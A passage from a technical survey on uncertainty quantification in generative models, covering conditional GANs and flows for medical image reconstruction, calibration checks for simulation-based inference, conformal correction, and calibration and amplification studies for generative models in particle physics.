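The posterior is crude. It treats the last-layer weights as independent, estimates the curvature from 1 or 2% of the training images, and uses a prior with a fixed, untuned width. These choices affect the size of the uncertainty, but filtering tests only how it ranks the samples.

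Generating five more images takes 250 network evaluations on top of the original 50. One extra image with half as many steps takes 25, and it still gave a distance of 10.36 on the second diffusion model. Lao Beyer and Karaman compared the computation for flow matching on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. Generating one image took 4.6 trillion operations, UA-Flow took 5.8 trillion including generation, BayesDiff 10.3 trillion and the Laplace method with CLIP 31.4 trillion. The Laplace method filtered better than plain UA-Flow. Drawing several images from UA-Flow's predicted distribution and comparing them with CLIP raised its total to 8.9 trillion operations. The filtered images then had a lower distance than the Laplace method's on ImageNet but a higher one on CIFAR-10.

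## Image reconstruction and parameter estimation with conditional models

A reconstructed scan has a true version, unlike the generated ImageNet pictures, which the Laplace method could only rank by uncertainty. A scanner records measurements y of an organ whose true image is x, and because the measurements are noisy or incomplete, many images fit them. A conditional model takes y and random noise z and outputs one candidate image, G(z, y). If the model is good, its samples follow the posterior p(x|y). This posterior is over images, with the network's weights fixed. Researchers report the spread of the samples as the predictive uncertainty. The same approach works when the unknown is a short list of numbers, such as the parameters of a simulator.

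### Why a conditional GAN ignores its noise

A training archive usually has one good image for each set of measurements. A generator that always returns that image, regardless of its noise input, matches the archive perfectly, and the discriminator cannot penalize it because it is never shown a second valid image for the same measurements. In *Deep Bayesian Inversion*, Adler and Öktem (2018) encountered this problem in computed tomography (CT), where their ordinary conditional GAN produced nearly identical samples and grossly underestimated the standard deviation. Common remedies for mode collapse compare batches of real and generated images, which is not possible here because each set of measurements has only one real image.

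They instead showed the discriminator two images at once. It sees either the true image with a generated one, in either order, or two generated images. The generator minimizes, and the discriminator maximizes, the average of

½ D(x, G(z₂, y), y) + ½ D(G(z₁, y), x, y) − D(G(z₁, y), G(z₂, y), y)

The discriminator can now detect a generator that ignores its noise, because the generator's own pairs contain two identical images and the mixed pairs usually don't. Adler and Öktem proved that this change does not alter which generator is best. The change doesn't rule out collapse entirely, since a generator that memorized every training image exactly would produce identical images in both kinds of pair.

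They tested the method on abdominal scans with 2% of the normal X-ray dose, training on nine patients and evaluating on a tenth. The tenth patient's reconstruction showed a dark spot in the liver that might have been a tumour. They generated 1,000 samples of the slice in 40 seconds and measured the contrast between the spot and its surroundings in each. The contrast exceeded 10 Hounsfield units, the brightness scale of CT, in more than 95% of the samples, and the normal-dose scan confirmed that the spot was real. One case is not enough to establish that findings given 95% probability are real 95% of the time. Some samples also contained white blobs in the liver that resembled blood vessels filled with contrast agent, which some of the training patients had received.

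For comparison, Adler and Öktem trained two ordinary regression networks. One learned the mean image by minimizing the squared error, and the other learned the variance by predicting the squared errors of the first. Their results agreed well with the mean and standard deviation of the samples and took 80 milliseconds. However, a variance for each pixel is not enough to answer the question about the liver, because the contrast is an average over many pixels. If 100 pixels each have a standard deviation of 20 units, their average has a standard deviation of 2 if they vary independently and 20 if they are perfectly correlated. The regression approach required assuming independence, which Adler and Öktem say significantly underestimates the variance.

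### A reward for the right amount of spread

Bendel, Ahmad and Schniter (2022), in *A Regularized Conditional GAN for Posterior Sampling in Image Recovery Problems*, kept the ordinary discriminator and changed the generator's loss. For each y, the generator draws P images x̂₁, …, x̂_P with average x̄, and minimizes

β_adv L_adv + E‖x − x̄‖₁ − β_SD · c · Σᵢ E‖x̂ᵢ − x̄‖₁

L_adv is the usual Wasserstein loss, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences over all pixels. The second term moves the average towards the true image, and the third rewards spread. The constant c = √(π / (2P(P − 1))) makes the reward for a Gaussian pixel equal to β_SD times its standard deviation.

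The proof that this recovers the right mean and variance treats the pixels as independent Gaussians given y. Suppose the true pixel has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and the samples have μ and σ. The difference x − x̄ is then Gaussian with mean μ₀ − μ and variance σ₀² + σ²/P. Its average absolute value is smallest at μ = μ₀, whatever σ is, which settles the mean. The cost that remains is

J(σ) = √(2/π) · √(σ₀² + σ²/P) − β_SD σ

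The derivative of the loss is zero at σ = σ₀ when β_SD = √(2 / (πP(P + 1))). Bendel and colleagues used P = 2 in practice, which gives β_SD ≈ 0.33. With this value and σ₀ = 1, the loss is 0.80 for a collapsed generator (σ = 0), 0.65 at σ = 1 and 0.73 at σ = 2.

A squared error would not work, because it adds σ²/P to the cost and so on its own pushes the spread to zero. Subtracting a variance reward of σ²/P cancels that term exactly, and the cost then no longer depends on σ.

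The proof averages over many possible images for the same measurements, which the archive doesn't contain. For a single training pair, σ₀ is effectively zero and J is lowest at σ = 0, so a generator able to memorize would still collapse. Two things help prevent this. A network must treat similar measurements similarly, and Bendel and colleagues tune β_SD on validation images outside the training set. If the samples come from the true posterior, the squared error of one sample is 2P/(P + 1) times that of an average of P samples. For P = 8 the ratio is 16/9, or 2.5 decibels. They raise β_SD if averaging helps less than this, because the samples are then too alike, and lower it if averaging helps more.

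This rule also makes the variance of the samples equal the squared error of their mean when the ratio is exactly 16/9, even if that mean is biased. But the rule adds up errors over all pixels and validation images, so the spread can still be too small for difficult scans and too large for easy ones.

### Results on brain scans

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is slow, but scanners can speed it up by collecting only part of the data. Bendel and colleagues trained their model, rcGAN, on 12,200 brain images. The table shows results when the scanner collects an eighth of the data. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses squared error in decibels, and higher is better. The conditional Fréchet inception distance (CFID) compares real and generated images given their measurements, and lower is better. Langevin sampling is a slower method that refines each image over many network evaluations.

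| Method | PSNR, one sample | PSNR, average of eight | Gain | CFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin sampling | 32.17 | 33.74 | 1.57 | 7.34 |
| GAN with two-image discriminator | 31.31 | 33.26 | 1.95 | 10.10 |
| GAN with squared-error penalty, no reward | 34.89 | 34.90 | 0.01 | 6.04 |
| rcGAN | 32.32 | 35.01 | 2.69 | 4.87 |
| pcaGAN (2024) | 33.28 | 35.61 | 2.33 | – |

True posterior samples would give a gain of about 2.5. The GAN with only a squared-error penalty collapsed, as the theory predicts. The two-image discriminator prevents complete collapse but leaves too little spread. rcGAN and pcaGAN come close to 2.5. The GANs took 217 milliseconds for four images, and Langevin sampling took 14 minutes.

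rcGAN estimates spreads better than means. A network trained to output one best image reached a PSNR of 36.49, against 35.42 for the average of 32 rcGAN samples, so the average has a squared error about 28% larger. Using only 32 samples would account for about 3 of those 28 percentage points. Bendel and colleagues say that image quality at this speed is below clinical standards, and that radiologists may not gain much from maps of pixel-wise standard deviation.

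A map of that kind also doesn't show which pixels vary together. *pcaGAN* (Bendel, Ahmad and Schniter, 2024), from the same group, adds terms for the main directions of variation, the principal components of the posterior covariance. For each direction v̂ₖ, the generator is trained to maximize [v̂ₖ · (x − μ)]², the squared projection of the true image's deviation from the mean. If the deviation in two pixels is (3, 1), the direction (1, 0) scores 9 and (0, 1) scores 1, so training turns the samples' main direction towards the first. Another term, (1 − λₖ/λ̂ₖ)², matches the samples' variance λ̂ₖ along each direction to an estimate λₖ of the true variance.

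On Gaussian data with a known posterior, pcaGAN approximated the posterior more closely than rcGAN at every problem size from 10 to 100 dimensions. But real multi-coil scans have 2.4 million dimensions, and memory limited pcaGAN to one principal direction. The variance along that direction, λₖ, is estimated from eleven images, ten of them produced by the generator, so the real data correct it only weakly.

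### One autoencoder for every kind of damage

A conditional GAN needs new training whenever the type of damage changes. Böhm, Lanusse and Seljak (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Generative Models*, avoid this by training a variational autoencoder once, on clean images, and then searching its latent space for codes whose decoded image fits the damaged one. With a decoder g and some pixels masked, the log posterior of a code z is

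log p(z|y) = −Σ (g(z)ᵢ − yᵢ)² / 2σᵢ² − Σ zⱼ² / 2 + constant

The first sum runs over the visible pixels and the second comes from the Gaussian prior. A blur or a different mask changes only the first term. The variance σᵢ² has to cover both the noise in the data and the decoder's reconstruction error. If these have standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1, their variances add up to 0.26, so σᵢ is 0.51. The formula printed in 2019 adds the inverse variances instead, which would give a σᵢ of 0.098, smaller than either source of error. The follow-up, *Probabilistic Auto-Encoder* (Böhm and Seljak, 2020), adds the variances.

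The posterior often has several peaks. The method starts an optimizer from about ten random codes, fits a Gaussian around each distinct peak it finds, and weights the peaks by their probability. In one test, a broad mask on a handwritten 4 left visible only strokes that could also belong to a 9. The posterior had two peaks, with 25% and 75% of the probability, and the decoded samples were a mixture of 4s and 9s. A pixel that was white in three quarters of the samples and black in the rest would have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. These two numbers are not enough to tell that the choice was between two digits.

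The result also depends on how well the latent prior matches the codes of real images. Böhm and colleagues therefore used a flow to map the codes to a standard Gaussian. The 2020 version instead trains an ordinary autoencoder and then fits a flow to its codes. With 32 latent dimensions, its samples had a Fréchet inception distance of 35.4, compared with 102.4 for a variational autoencoder without special tuning.

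These experiments show a few plausible reconstructions but do not measure how often the true image falls inside the stated uncertainty. The decoder's weights are also fixed, so no latent code can produce a rare kind of lesion that the decoder cannot represent. The uncertainty estimate accounts for this only through the average reconstruction error in σᵢ.

### Flows that fill in the missing measurements

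A conditional flow trains by maximizing log p(x|y), without a discriminator or a reward for spread. The likelihood sets the width itself, much as in the heteroscedastic loss. The flow of Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2023), in *A Conditional Normalizing Flow for Accelerated Multi-Coil MR Imaging*, generates only what the scanner did not measure:

x̂ = (I − A⁺A) h(z, y) + A⁺y

A is the measurement operator, A⁺ its pseudo-inverse and h the flow. If an image had only two numbers and the scanner measured the first as 3, a flow output of (3.4, 7) would become (3, 7). All samples then agree with the measurements, but they also contain the same measurement noise, which their spread does not reflect. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend the method for data with little noise. On brain and knee scans, it beat the two-image GAN and two slower samplers on almost all measures of accuracy.

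A flow can be trained on a single observation when no training images exist, as with a black hole. Bi, Fung and Zhang (2023), in *On the Quantification of Image Reconstruction Uncertainty without Training Data*, minimize the misfit to the measurements plus a penalty on implausible images, minus the logarithm of the flow's volume factor. The last term keeps the flow's distribution from shrinking to a point. In one dimension, with a misfit of (y − x)²/2s², where s is the assumed noise level, and no penalty, the best standard deviation for the flow is s. The uncertainty therefore depends directly on the noise level the user assumes and on the weight of the penalty. The flow also has to be retrained for each new observation.

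### Posteriors for simulator parameters

Scientists often have a simulator that turns parameters ψ, such as the density of matter in the universe, into artificial data y, but no formula for the likelihood p(y|ψ). In simulation-based inference, they draw many parameter values from a prior, simulate data for each, and train a conditional flow q(ψ|y) to maximize log q(ψ|y) over the pairs. With unlimited pairs and a flexible enough flow, this recovers the true posterior.

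A GAN can also approximate the posterior. In *Generative Bayesian Inference with GANs* (Wang and Ročková, 2022), a generator maps noise and data to parameter values, while a discriminator compares the resulting parameter-data pairs with simulated ones. The method is called B-GAN, but unlike the Bayesian GAN, it does not learn a distribution over network weights. Simulating across the whole prior is wasteful if the posterior is narrow, so a second round draws parameters from the region identified as plausible in the first round. It corrects for this by weighting each draw by the ratio of the prior to the new distribution. Wang and Ročková proved that, for suitable networks, the typical distance to the true posterior goes to zero as the data and the number of simulations grow. The theorem does not give the error for a particular network trained on 10,000 simulations.

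That error is easier to test here than in medical imaging, because the simulator supplies as many new cases with known answers as its running time allows. Simulation-based calibration, which Talts and colleagues proposed in 2018, works like this:

1. Draw a true value ψ* from the prior and simulate data y from it.
2. Draw L samples from q(ψ|y).
3. Count how many samples are smaller than ψ*. This is the rank, from 0 to L.
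4. Repeat for many simulations and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If q is the true posterior, ψ* is just one more draw from the same distribution as the samples, so every rank is equally likely. Take L = 3, a Gaussian posterior and 40 simulations. The expected counts are:

| Width of q | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Half the correct width | 14 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
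| Twice the correct width | 7 | 13 | 13 | 7 |

A U-shaped histogram means q is too narrow, a hump means it is too wide, and a slope means it is shifted. Forty simulations are too few to be sure, since chance moves a count of 10 by about 2.7. With 400, the end bars would each hold about 139 instead of 100, and chance would move a count of 100 by only about 9.

Expected coverage checks all the parameters together, whereas ranks check them one at a time. For each simulation, the test takes the highest-density region that holds, say, 68% of q and records whether ψ* lies inside. This is easy with a flow, because ψ* is inside if fewer than 68% of the samples have a higher density than ψ*. If q were a Gaussian with half the correct width, its 68% region would contain the truth in only 38% of cases, and its 95% region in only 67%.

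A network that ignores the data and always returns the prior passes both tests. Its ranks are uniformly distributed and its expected coverage is perfect, because the true values do come from the prior. A user therefore also has to check that the posterior is narrower than the prior.

### Overconfident posteriors

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference*, found that all the main families of methods they tested could produce overconfident posteriors. Some of these methods train a network to model the posterior, others train a classifier or a model of the likelihood, and the oldest keep the parameters whose simulated data resemble the observation. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), a thesis that builds on this work, argues that a posterior that is too narrow is worse than one that is too wide. Science advances by excluding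 wrong hypotheses, and a posterior that is too narrow may exclude the true parameters, whereas one that is too wide only fails to exclude some wrong ones. This argument favours cautious methods, but a very wide posterior wastes an expensive observation.

Ensembles made the posteriors more reliable in the experiments of Hermans and colleagues, and the law of total variance explains why. Suppose the true posterior has a standard deviation of 1, and two flows each give a standard deviation of 0.6, one centred 0.8 too low and the other 0.8 too high. Their average has the correct variance of 1, with 0.36 from the spread of each flow and 0.64 from the difference between their centres. Averaging would not remove an error that both flows shared. If the flows were already calibrated but disagreed, averaging would usually make the posterior too wide, which is the less harmful error according to the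 thesis.

With very few simulations, many networks fit the data equally well, and any single one tends to be overconfident. *Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024), by Delaunoy and colleagues, therefore averages over a posterior on the network weights. With about ten simulations, the prior over the weights largely determines the answer. A standard Gaussian on each weight has no particular meaning for ψ, so Delaunoy and colleagues designed priors for this task. A sensible requirement is that averaging over untrained networks returns the prior over ψ, which is uninformative but calibrated, so that the posterior narrows only as simulations justify it. They report well-calibrated posteriors on their benchmarks with as few as about ten simulations, and informative ones on a cosmology problem with a few hundred. This is one of the few cases in which Bayesian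 weights have passed a direct test of coverage.

### Conformal correction

Conformal prediction corrects a model's uncertainty estimates after training, without changing the model. It needs n calibration cases with known answers that the model has not trained on. The score for each case is r = |truth − m(y)| / s(y), where m(y) and s(y) are the mean and standard deviation of the model's samples for input y. For a target coverage of 1 − α, r̂ is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the scores are sorted in increasing order. The corrected interval for a new case is m(y) ± r̂ · s(y).

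For example, suppose nine calibration cases have scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.2, 1.6, 1.9, 2.4 and 3.5. For 80% coverage, r̂ is the score in position 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is 2.4, almost twice the 1.28 that a calibrated Gaussian would need. If the new case comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order, so it is at most the eighth-smallest calibration score with 80% probability. This coverage holds even for a bad model, though its intervals will be wide.

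Doctors rarely need a separate interval for each pixel of an image. Bendel and colleagues call rigorous intervals a promising use of pcaGAN's samples. In 2024, Wen, Ahmad and Schniter applied conformal prediction to the output of a classifier that looks for disease in MRI reconstructions. Their interval contains, with a chosen probability, the output the classifier would have given for the true image. If the interval is too wide to support a decision, the scanner can collect more data and the interval can be recalculated.

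The guarantee is for average coverage, so it can hold overall and still fail for rare observations. Cabezas and colleagues addressed this for simulation-based inference in 2025 with CP4SBI, which adapts the correction to the region of the observation. Such corrections need enough calibration cases in every region, which are hard to get when the simulator is slow or the disease is rare. They also depend on the calibration cases resembling the new one. If the hospital replaces its scanner, or the real universe differs from the simulated one, the new score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores, and the guarantee no longer holds.

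## Testing whether the uncertainties are right

Simulation-based calibration and conformal prediction both require a true value for every test case. When a model generates particle collisions or faces without conditioning on an input, there is no true value to compare each sample with, so we must define what an error bar on the learned distribution means before we can test it.

Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, distinguish the uncertainty of one generated example from that of a quantity computed from many, such as the count in a histogram bin. Coverage is hard to define for a single example because the model can't generate the same example twice. A bin, however, has a true value, which is the share of the true distribution that falls into it. If a flow puts 5.2 ± 0.3% of its events in a bin and the true share is 5.0%,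 the interval contains the true value.

A user can draw many samples from one trained model and check whether the counts in a bin scatter as much as the stated uncertainty. A model that puts 20% too many events in that bin can pass this check because all its samples share the error. Comparing the model with independent real data would expose the error, but this requires a lot of data, and physicists use generative models as fast simulators because such data take too long to produce. Toy problems avoid this difficulty because researchers choose the true distribution themselves.

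### Coverage on a ring

Bieringer, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Bayesian Generative Machine Learning for Bayesiamplification*, worked out such a test for a continuous flow trained by flow matching. Their data were points in the plane that form a ring. The angle is uniform, and the radius is 4 plus a random number from a gamma distribution, so the ring has a sharp inner edge and a long outer tail. The flow had only 2,498 weights and trained on 10,000 points. The test has five steps:

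1. Divide the plane into n bins that each hold the same share of the true distribution, so that the correct answer for every bin is 1/n.
2. Train a Bayesian flow on a fresh training set and draw 10 to 50 sets of weights.
3. Generate a large sample with each set of weights and count the points in each bin. The middle 68% of the counts, for example, form the 68% interval for that bin.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for five independent training sets, and record how many of the five intervals contain 1/n.
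5. Average this coverage over all bins, and compare it with the stated confidence at 50 levels between 0 and 100%.

The average in step 5 is necessary because five trainings can give a single bin a coverage of only 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. The average is less precise than it would be if the bins were independent, because the same five flows supply every bin. If the errors in all bins rose and fell together, a coverage of 68% would have a standard error of about 21 percentage points.

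The group compared two ways of sampling the weights, mean-field variational inference and AdamMCMC. In the first, computing a continuous flow's likelihood at every training step takes too long, so the flow-matching loss replaces it, and a factor k on the KL term makes up for the difference. A larger k keeps the weights closer to the prior, which gives smoother densities and wider intervals. AdamMCMC is a Monte Carlo method that starts from a trained network. Each step proposes new weights by adding noise of size σ to those an ordinary optimizer would choose next, then accepts or rejects the proposal using the likelihood.

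The intervals from AdamMCMC were too narrow for small σ and too wide for large σ, and their coverage was closest to the stated confidence at σ = 0.1. The size of the proposed steps, which σ sets, would not affect the final distribution in an exact Monte Carlo run of unlimited length. Its influence here suggests that the finite run did not reproduce the posterior exactly. The calibration was thus partly a result of choosing σ using the known truth, as Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge. In an application, the user would need a validation region or a large held-out dataset to choose σ.

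### The sharp edge

With k = 10 and many bins, the variational flow also seemed well calibrated, but only because two errors cancelled in the overall average. Its coverage at each radius was too low between radii 4 and 5, where the density rises steeply, and slightly too high farther out. AdamMCMC was well calibrated near this edge and slightly too cautious beyond it.

The two methods gave uncertainties of nearly the same size, so the difference came from the average prediction. The KL term had smoothed the variational flow's density, which left too few points below a radius of 4.5 and too many between 4.5 and 5. Raising k to 50 made this worse. Lowering it to 5 confined the smoothing to radii below 4.3 but put too many points in the tail. The smoothing resembles the Bayesian flow's error at the Z peak, which every sampled flow made too wide.

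Calibration also depended on bin size. With only a few large bins, both methods gave intervals that were too wide, because local errors average out over a large area. A flow calibrated for one histogram may therefore be miscalibrated for a coarser one.

### What a generated sample is worth

Physicists can also use a calibrated uncertainty to estimate how many events are worth generating. Suppose 10,000 training events fill 100 equal bins with 100 events each. Counts of independent events fluctuate by their square root, so each bin has a relative error of 10%. A flow trained on the same events might estimate a bin's share with a relative error of 5%, because it also uses the events in neighbouring bins. Reaching 5% by counting would take 400 independent events in that bin, so the generated sample is as precise there as a training set four times the size. Physicists call this gain amplification.

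In general, let ḡ be the average count that the sampled flows put in a bin and σ_g its standard deviation between them. Equating the relative error of t independent events with that of the model gives

1/√t = σ_g / ḡ,  so  t = (ḡ / σ_g)²

If the flows put 10,000 ± 500 generated points in the bin, t is 400. Adding t over all bins and dividing by the number of training events gives the amplification factor.

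Since the variance of a count equals its mean, one could also set t = σ_g². Bieringer and colleagues rejected this because exaggerated uncertainties would make the sample look more valuable. Doubling σ_g would quadruple t, whereas in the formula above it reduces t to a quarter.

On the ring, the amplification factor with AdamMCMC was about 0.012 times the number of bins, so the flow was equivalent to about 120 independent events in each bin, regardless of its size. The training set already has 100 points per bin when there are 100 bins, so the flow gains almost nothing. With 10,000 bins, the training set has only one point per bin, and the flow is equivalent to about a hundred times as many events. The variational flow's factor was smaller, at 0.0043 ± 0.0029 times the number of bins.

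To check these figures, the group compared the flow's average histogram with that of a true sample of the equivalent size. If the figures are right, both histograms should be equally far from the true distribution, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They were for AdamMCMC with more than about a thousand bins. With fewer bins, the intervals were too wide, so the estimate was too cautious. When the bins were small, the variational flow was farther from the true distribution than its equivalent size implied, because its uncertainty did not account for the error at the edge.

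### Forecasting the gain without the truth

Bahl, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Generative Amplification*, developed two estimates for applications without a known truth or a large held-out sample. The first considers a region that contains a share I of the events. With n independent events, the estimate of I has variance I(1 − I)/n. The variance due to the model is the variance of the share between sampled networks, minus the counting noise of the generated samples. Equating the two gives

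n_equiv = I(1 − I) / σ²_model,  G = n_equiv / n_train

where G is the amplification factor. Their example is a Gaussian of width 1 whose mean is unknown. The "generative model" estimates the mean from n_train points, with an error of 1/√n_train. For the share between 0 and 0.5, I is 0.19 and I(1 − I) is 0.155. A small shift in the mean changes this share by 0.047 times the shift, so σ²_model is 0.0022/n_train. G is therefore about 70, and a simulation with 1,000 training points agreed.

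The same fitted Gaussian gains much less for other quantities. The share above 0 is more sensitive to the mean, changing by 0.40 times the shift in the mean, and its G is 0.25/0.159 ≈ 1.6. For the mean, G is exactly 1, because the generated points have the same mean as the training points.

The group tested the method on rings in two and four dimensions, using a Bayesian network that generates one coordinate after another. For a region near the inner side of the ring, the estimated gains of 2.6 and 1.9 agreed well with the true ones. Combining 18 of the 20 regions gave an estimated gain of about 7 in two dimensions, close to the true value, but 2.8 in four dimensions, where the true value was 1.3. In the outer tail, the method correctly predicted that the generated sample was worth less than the training data. Bahl and colleagues warn that with too few training events, the estimated uncertainty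 becomes unreliable and the estimate of G may be too high.

The second estimate compares generated and training events directly. A classifier trained to tell them apart reduces each event to one number, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of that number. For two samples of sizes n₁ and n₂ from the same distribution, the expected gap is 0.87 · √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). The equivalent size is the n₁ for which this formula gives the gap measured between a very large generated sample and the training set.

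This test is better at detecting a loss than at measuring a gain. With 1,000 training events, the expected gap is 0.039 for 1,000 further true events, 0.0288 for 10,000 and 0.0275 for an unlimited number. Individual comparisons vary by about 0.008, so gains of 10 and 1,000 look nearly the same. The result also depends on which quantity the test uses. When the two-dimensional ring was compared with a large held-out sample, G was 3.8 using the radius alone and 0.04 using the classifier's output, which reflects errors of every kind.

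The physics test used simulated pairs of top quarks and three flow-matching networks: an ordinary transformer and two designs, L-GATr and LLoCa, that build in the symmetries of relativity. Ten separately trained copies of each supplied the uncertainty. For events without additional jets, there were about 500,000 training events and 8 million held-out ones. These are the values of G from the classifier test against the held-out events:

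| Network | All events | Pair mass from 2 to 2.2 TeV |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.0004 | 0.06 |
| L-GATr | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| LLoCa | 0.03 | 1.7 |

Over all events, even the best network was equivalent to only about 15,000 true events, a small fraction of its training set. In the high-mass region, which contains about 400 training events, LLoCa achieved a modest gain. The first method ranked the networks in the same order in this region, with G below 1 for the transformer, slightly below 1 for L-GATr and slightly above 1 for LLoCa.

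For events with four additional jets, the training set had only 200,000 events, about 40 of them in the high-mass region. The first method gave gains of around 10 for both relativistic designs. Nobody could check these gains, because the held-out set was no larger than the training set. An error common to all ten copies would make the gains look larger than they are.

### The objection that a model adds no information

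Badaracco and colleagues object that generated events are not independent draws from the true distribution. The events all come from one model fitted to a finite sample, so generating more of them cannot add information beyond what that sample contains. A sufficiently powerful test therefore rejects every fitted model once it has enough real data, even if the model's form is exactly right.

A model with P parameters trained on N events has an average KL divergence of P/2N from the truth, which the most powerful test can detect with roughly N/P test events. For a mixture of 64 Gaussians in two dimensions, which has 383 parameters, trained on 100,000 events, that is about 260 test events. A test that looks for many kinds of deviation at once needs more. In one experiment, a test with 500 adjustable bumps began to reject such mixtures above about 10,000 test events and almost always rejected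 them by 100,000.

This is consistent with a G of 70 for the Gaussian. A test for any deviation detects the error in the fitted mean once the test sample is about as large as the training set. The share between 0 and 0.5 hardly depends on that error, so it remains accurate to a much higher precision. The two columns of the table above differ for the same reason, since a classifier with access to all events detects errors that matter little in one region.

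Badaracco and colleagues propose including the fit's uncertainty in the test. Suppose a fit to 1,000 points gives a mean of 0.03 with an uncertainty of 0.032, and 100,000 new points give 0.000 ± 0.003. A test that treats the fitted mean as exact gives a deviation of 9.5 standard deviations, while one that lets the mean vary within its uncertainty gives 0.9. If the stated uncertainties are right, the second test's p-values are uniformly distributed, so the test also checks calibration without binning the data.

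The group estimated the uncertainty by drawing new training sets from the fitted model and refitting it to each one. In two dimensions, their Gaussian mixtures passed with up to 200,000 test events, twice the size of the training set. On a four-dimensional summary of simulated particle jets, the mixtures passed only up to about 20,000 events, but they failed before 10,000 when the test ignored the uncertainty.

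They applied the same idea to normalizing flows, combining 128 separately trained flows into a weighted sum and treating the weights as uncertain. In two dimensions, the median p-value was still 0.43 at 200,000 test events. In four dimensions, including the uncertainty made no difference, and the test rejected the ensemble by about 20,000 events. Changing the weights of fixed flows could not correct an error present in every combination of them. The experiment does not test the ordinary spread between flows, which is a different uncertainty estimate.

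### The reply from smoothness

Diefenbacher and colleagues accept that amplification seems to create information out of nothing, but argue that the extra information comes from assumptions. Their example is ten points drawn from a parabola. A parabola fitted to these points locates the minimum much better than the lowest point does, because the fit assumes the right shape. A neural network relies on a weaker assumption, roughly that the density is smooth, but this still improves on a histogram, which treats neighbouring bins as unrelated.

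The assumption helps only once. If someone trains a generative model on the ten points and then fits a parabola to the generated ones, Diefenbacher and colleagues expect no improvement over fitting the original ten. Amplification therefore measures how much the model improves on a plain histogram of the training data, not on the best possible analysis of that data.

They also cite a bound, derived from the entropy of histograms, for models without such assumptions. It limits n_equiv to about n_train to the power 1.5, so a model trained on 10,000 events could be equivalent to at most about a million. Even then, the histogram could have only about 100 bins, the number that the original 10,000 events support. Gains at much finer resolution, like those on the ring, must come from smoothness.

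The reply fails where the true distribution has a feature too fine for the training data to reveal. A generator would smooth away a narrow resonance in an unexpected place, just as the LHCb generators missed the turn in the kaon curve. Diefenbacher and colleagues therefore consider amplification reasonable for simulations, whose physics is known, but not for measured data that may contain something new. A network that is too small also limits n_equiv, and adding training events does not raise that limit.

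How much it matters whether the uncertainties are right depends on how the model is used. According to Badaracco and colleagues, qualitative checks are enough if an exact calculation later corrects the model's output, since a bad model then only wastes computing time. But if the learned distribution serves as the expected background in a search for new particles, its errors look exactly like a signal.

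### Two claims about calibration

The ring experiment of 2024 showed calibrated intervals for a statistical uncertainty learned by a generative network. Yet Butter and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that there were "no particle physics studies that show the correct calibration" of such uncertainties. Sascha Diefenbacher is an author of both papers, so the later group cannot have overlooked the earlier work.

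The two claims are compatible if a particle physics study must use collision events. The ring is two-dimensional and involves no physics. The method that passed was a Monte Carlo sampler tuned using the truth, whereas the Bayesian flows for collision events use variational inference, which failed at the ring's edge. The ring test also checked uncertainties on the share of events in a bin, while Butter and colleagues want an uncertainty on the density at each point of a 16-dimensional space.

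The top-quark study of Bahl and colleagues comes closest to a counterexample. In the high-mass region, for events without additional jets, the uncertainty estimated from ten networks agreed almost perfectly with the true deviation for the transformer and L-GATr. But this is only one region, and a standard deviation estimated from ten networks is uncertain by about 24%, so the comparison could detect uncertainties that were too small by a factor of two, but not ones that were too small by a fifth.

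Butter and colleagues leave the same gap, since they report no pulls for the statistical uncertainty. One could test it directly by training a Bayesian flow on each of, say, 50 independent sets of simulated top-quark events and comparing each flow's intervals with the share of events in each bin of a much larger sample. With 50 sets, the measured coverage of a 68% interval in a single bin would vary by about 7 percentage points by chance. Butter and colleagues had already generated up to 2.4 million such events, so the main obstacle is training so many flows.

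### Uncertainty in the quality score

Researchers usually judge an image generator by a single score, such as the Fréchet inception distance, computed for one trained model, but the score changes if they train the model again. In a large 2018 comparison of GANs, Lucic and colleagues found that most kinds could reach similar scores with enough tuning and random restarts. A lead of less than one point, like that of ProbGAN over the Bayesian GAN with the non-saturating objective, means little unless we know how much each score varies between training runs.

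*Towards Uncertainty Quantification in Generative Model Learning* (Morales, Jurie and Fadili, 2025) proposes reporting this variation as the uncertainty of a model's score S. It is the variance of S over many trainings from random starting weights, E[S²] − E[S]². In practice, the variance also includes noise from the limited number of real and generated examples used to compute the score. Generating more examples reduces only the noise from the generated ones.

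They used a precision–recall curve for their score. A point on the curve has recall β and precision α if some distribution makes up a share β of the real data and a share α of the generated data. Suppose half of the real images are cats and half are dogs, and the model generates only cats. Cats then make up half of the real data and all of the generated data, so the curve contains the point with recall 0.5 and precision 1. Recall cannot go above 0.5, however good the generated images are.

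Morales and colleagues trained diffusion models on 10,000 points from eight clusters arranged in a circle. They used networks with one, two, four or eight blocks of layers and trained each size 30 times. At each recall value, they marked the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the 30 precision values. This range was narrowest for the networks with two and four blocks. They suggest that the smallest network often got stuck in poor solutions and that the largest overfitted, but they did not test either explanation.

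With four blocks, reducing the number of training points from 10,000 to 7,500, 5,000 and 2,500 widened the bands and made the average curves worse, as expected if the variation reflects epistemic uncertainty. If the 30 models of each size shared one training set, the bands understate that uncertainty.

A narrow band does not rule out an error that all 30 models share. The bands also show the spread of individual training runs, which is about √30 ≈ 5.5 times the uncertainty of the average curve, so two models can have overlapping bands and still differ reliably on average.

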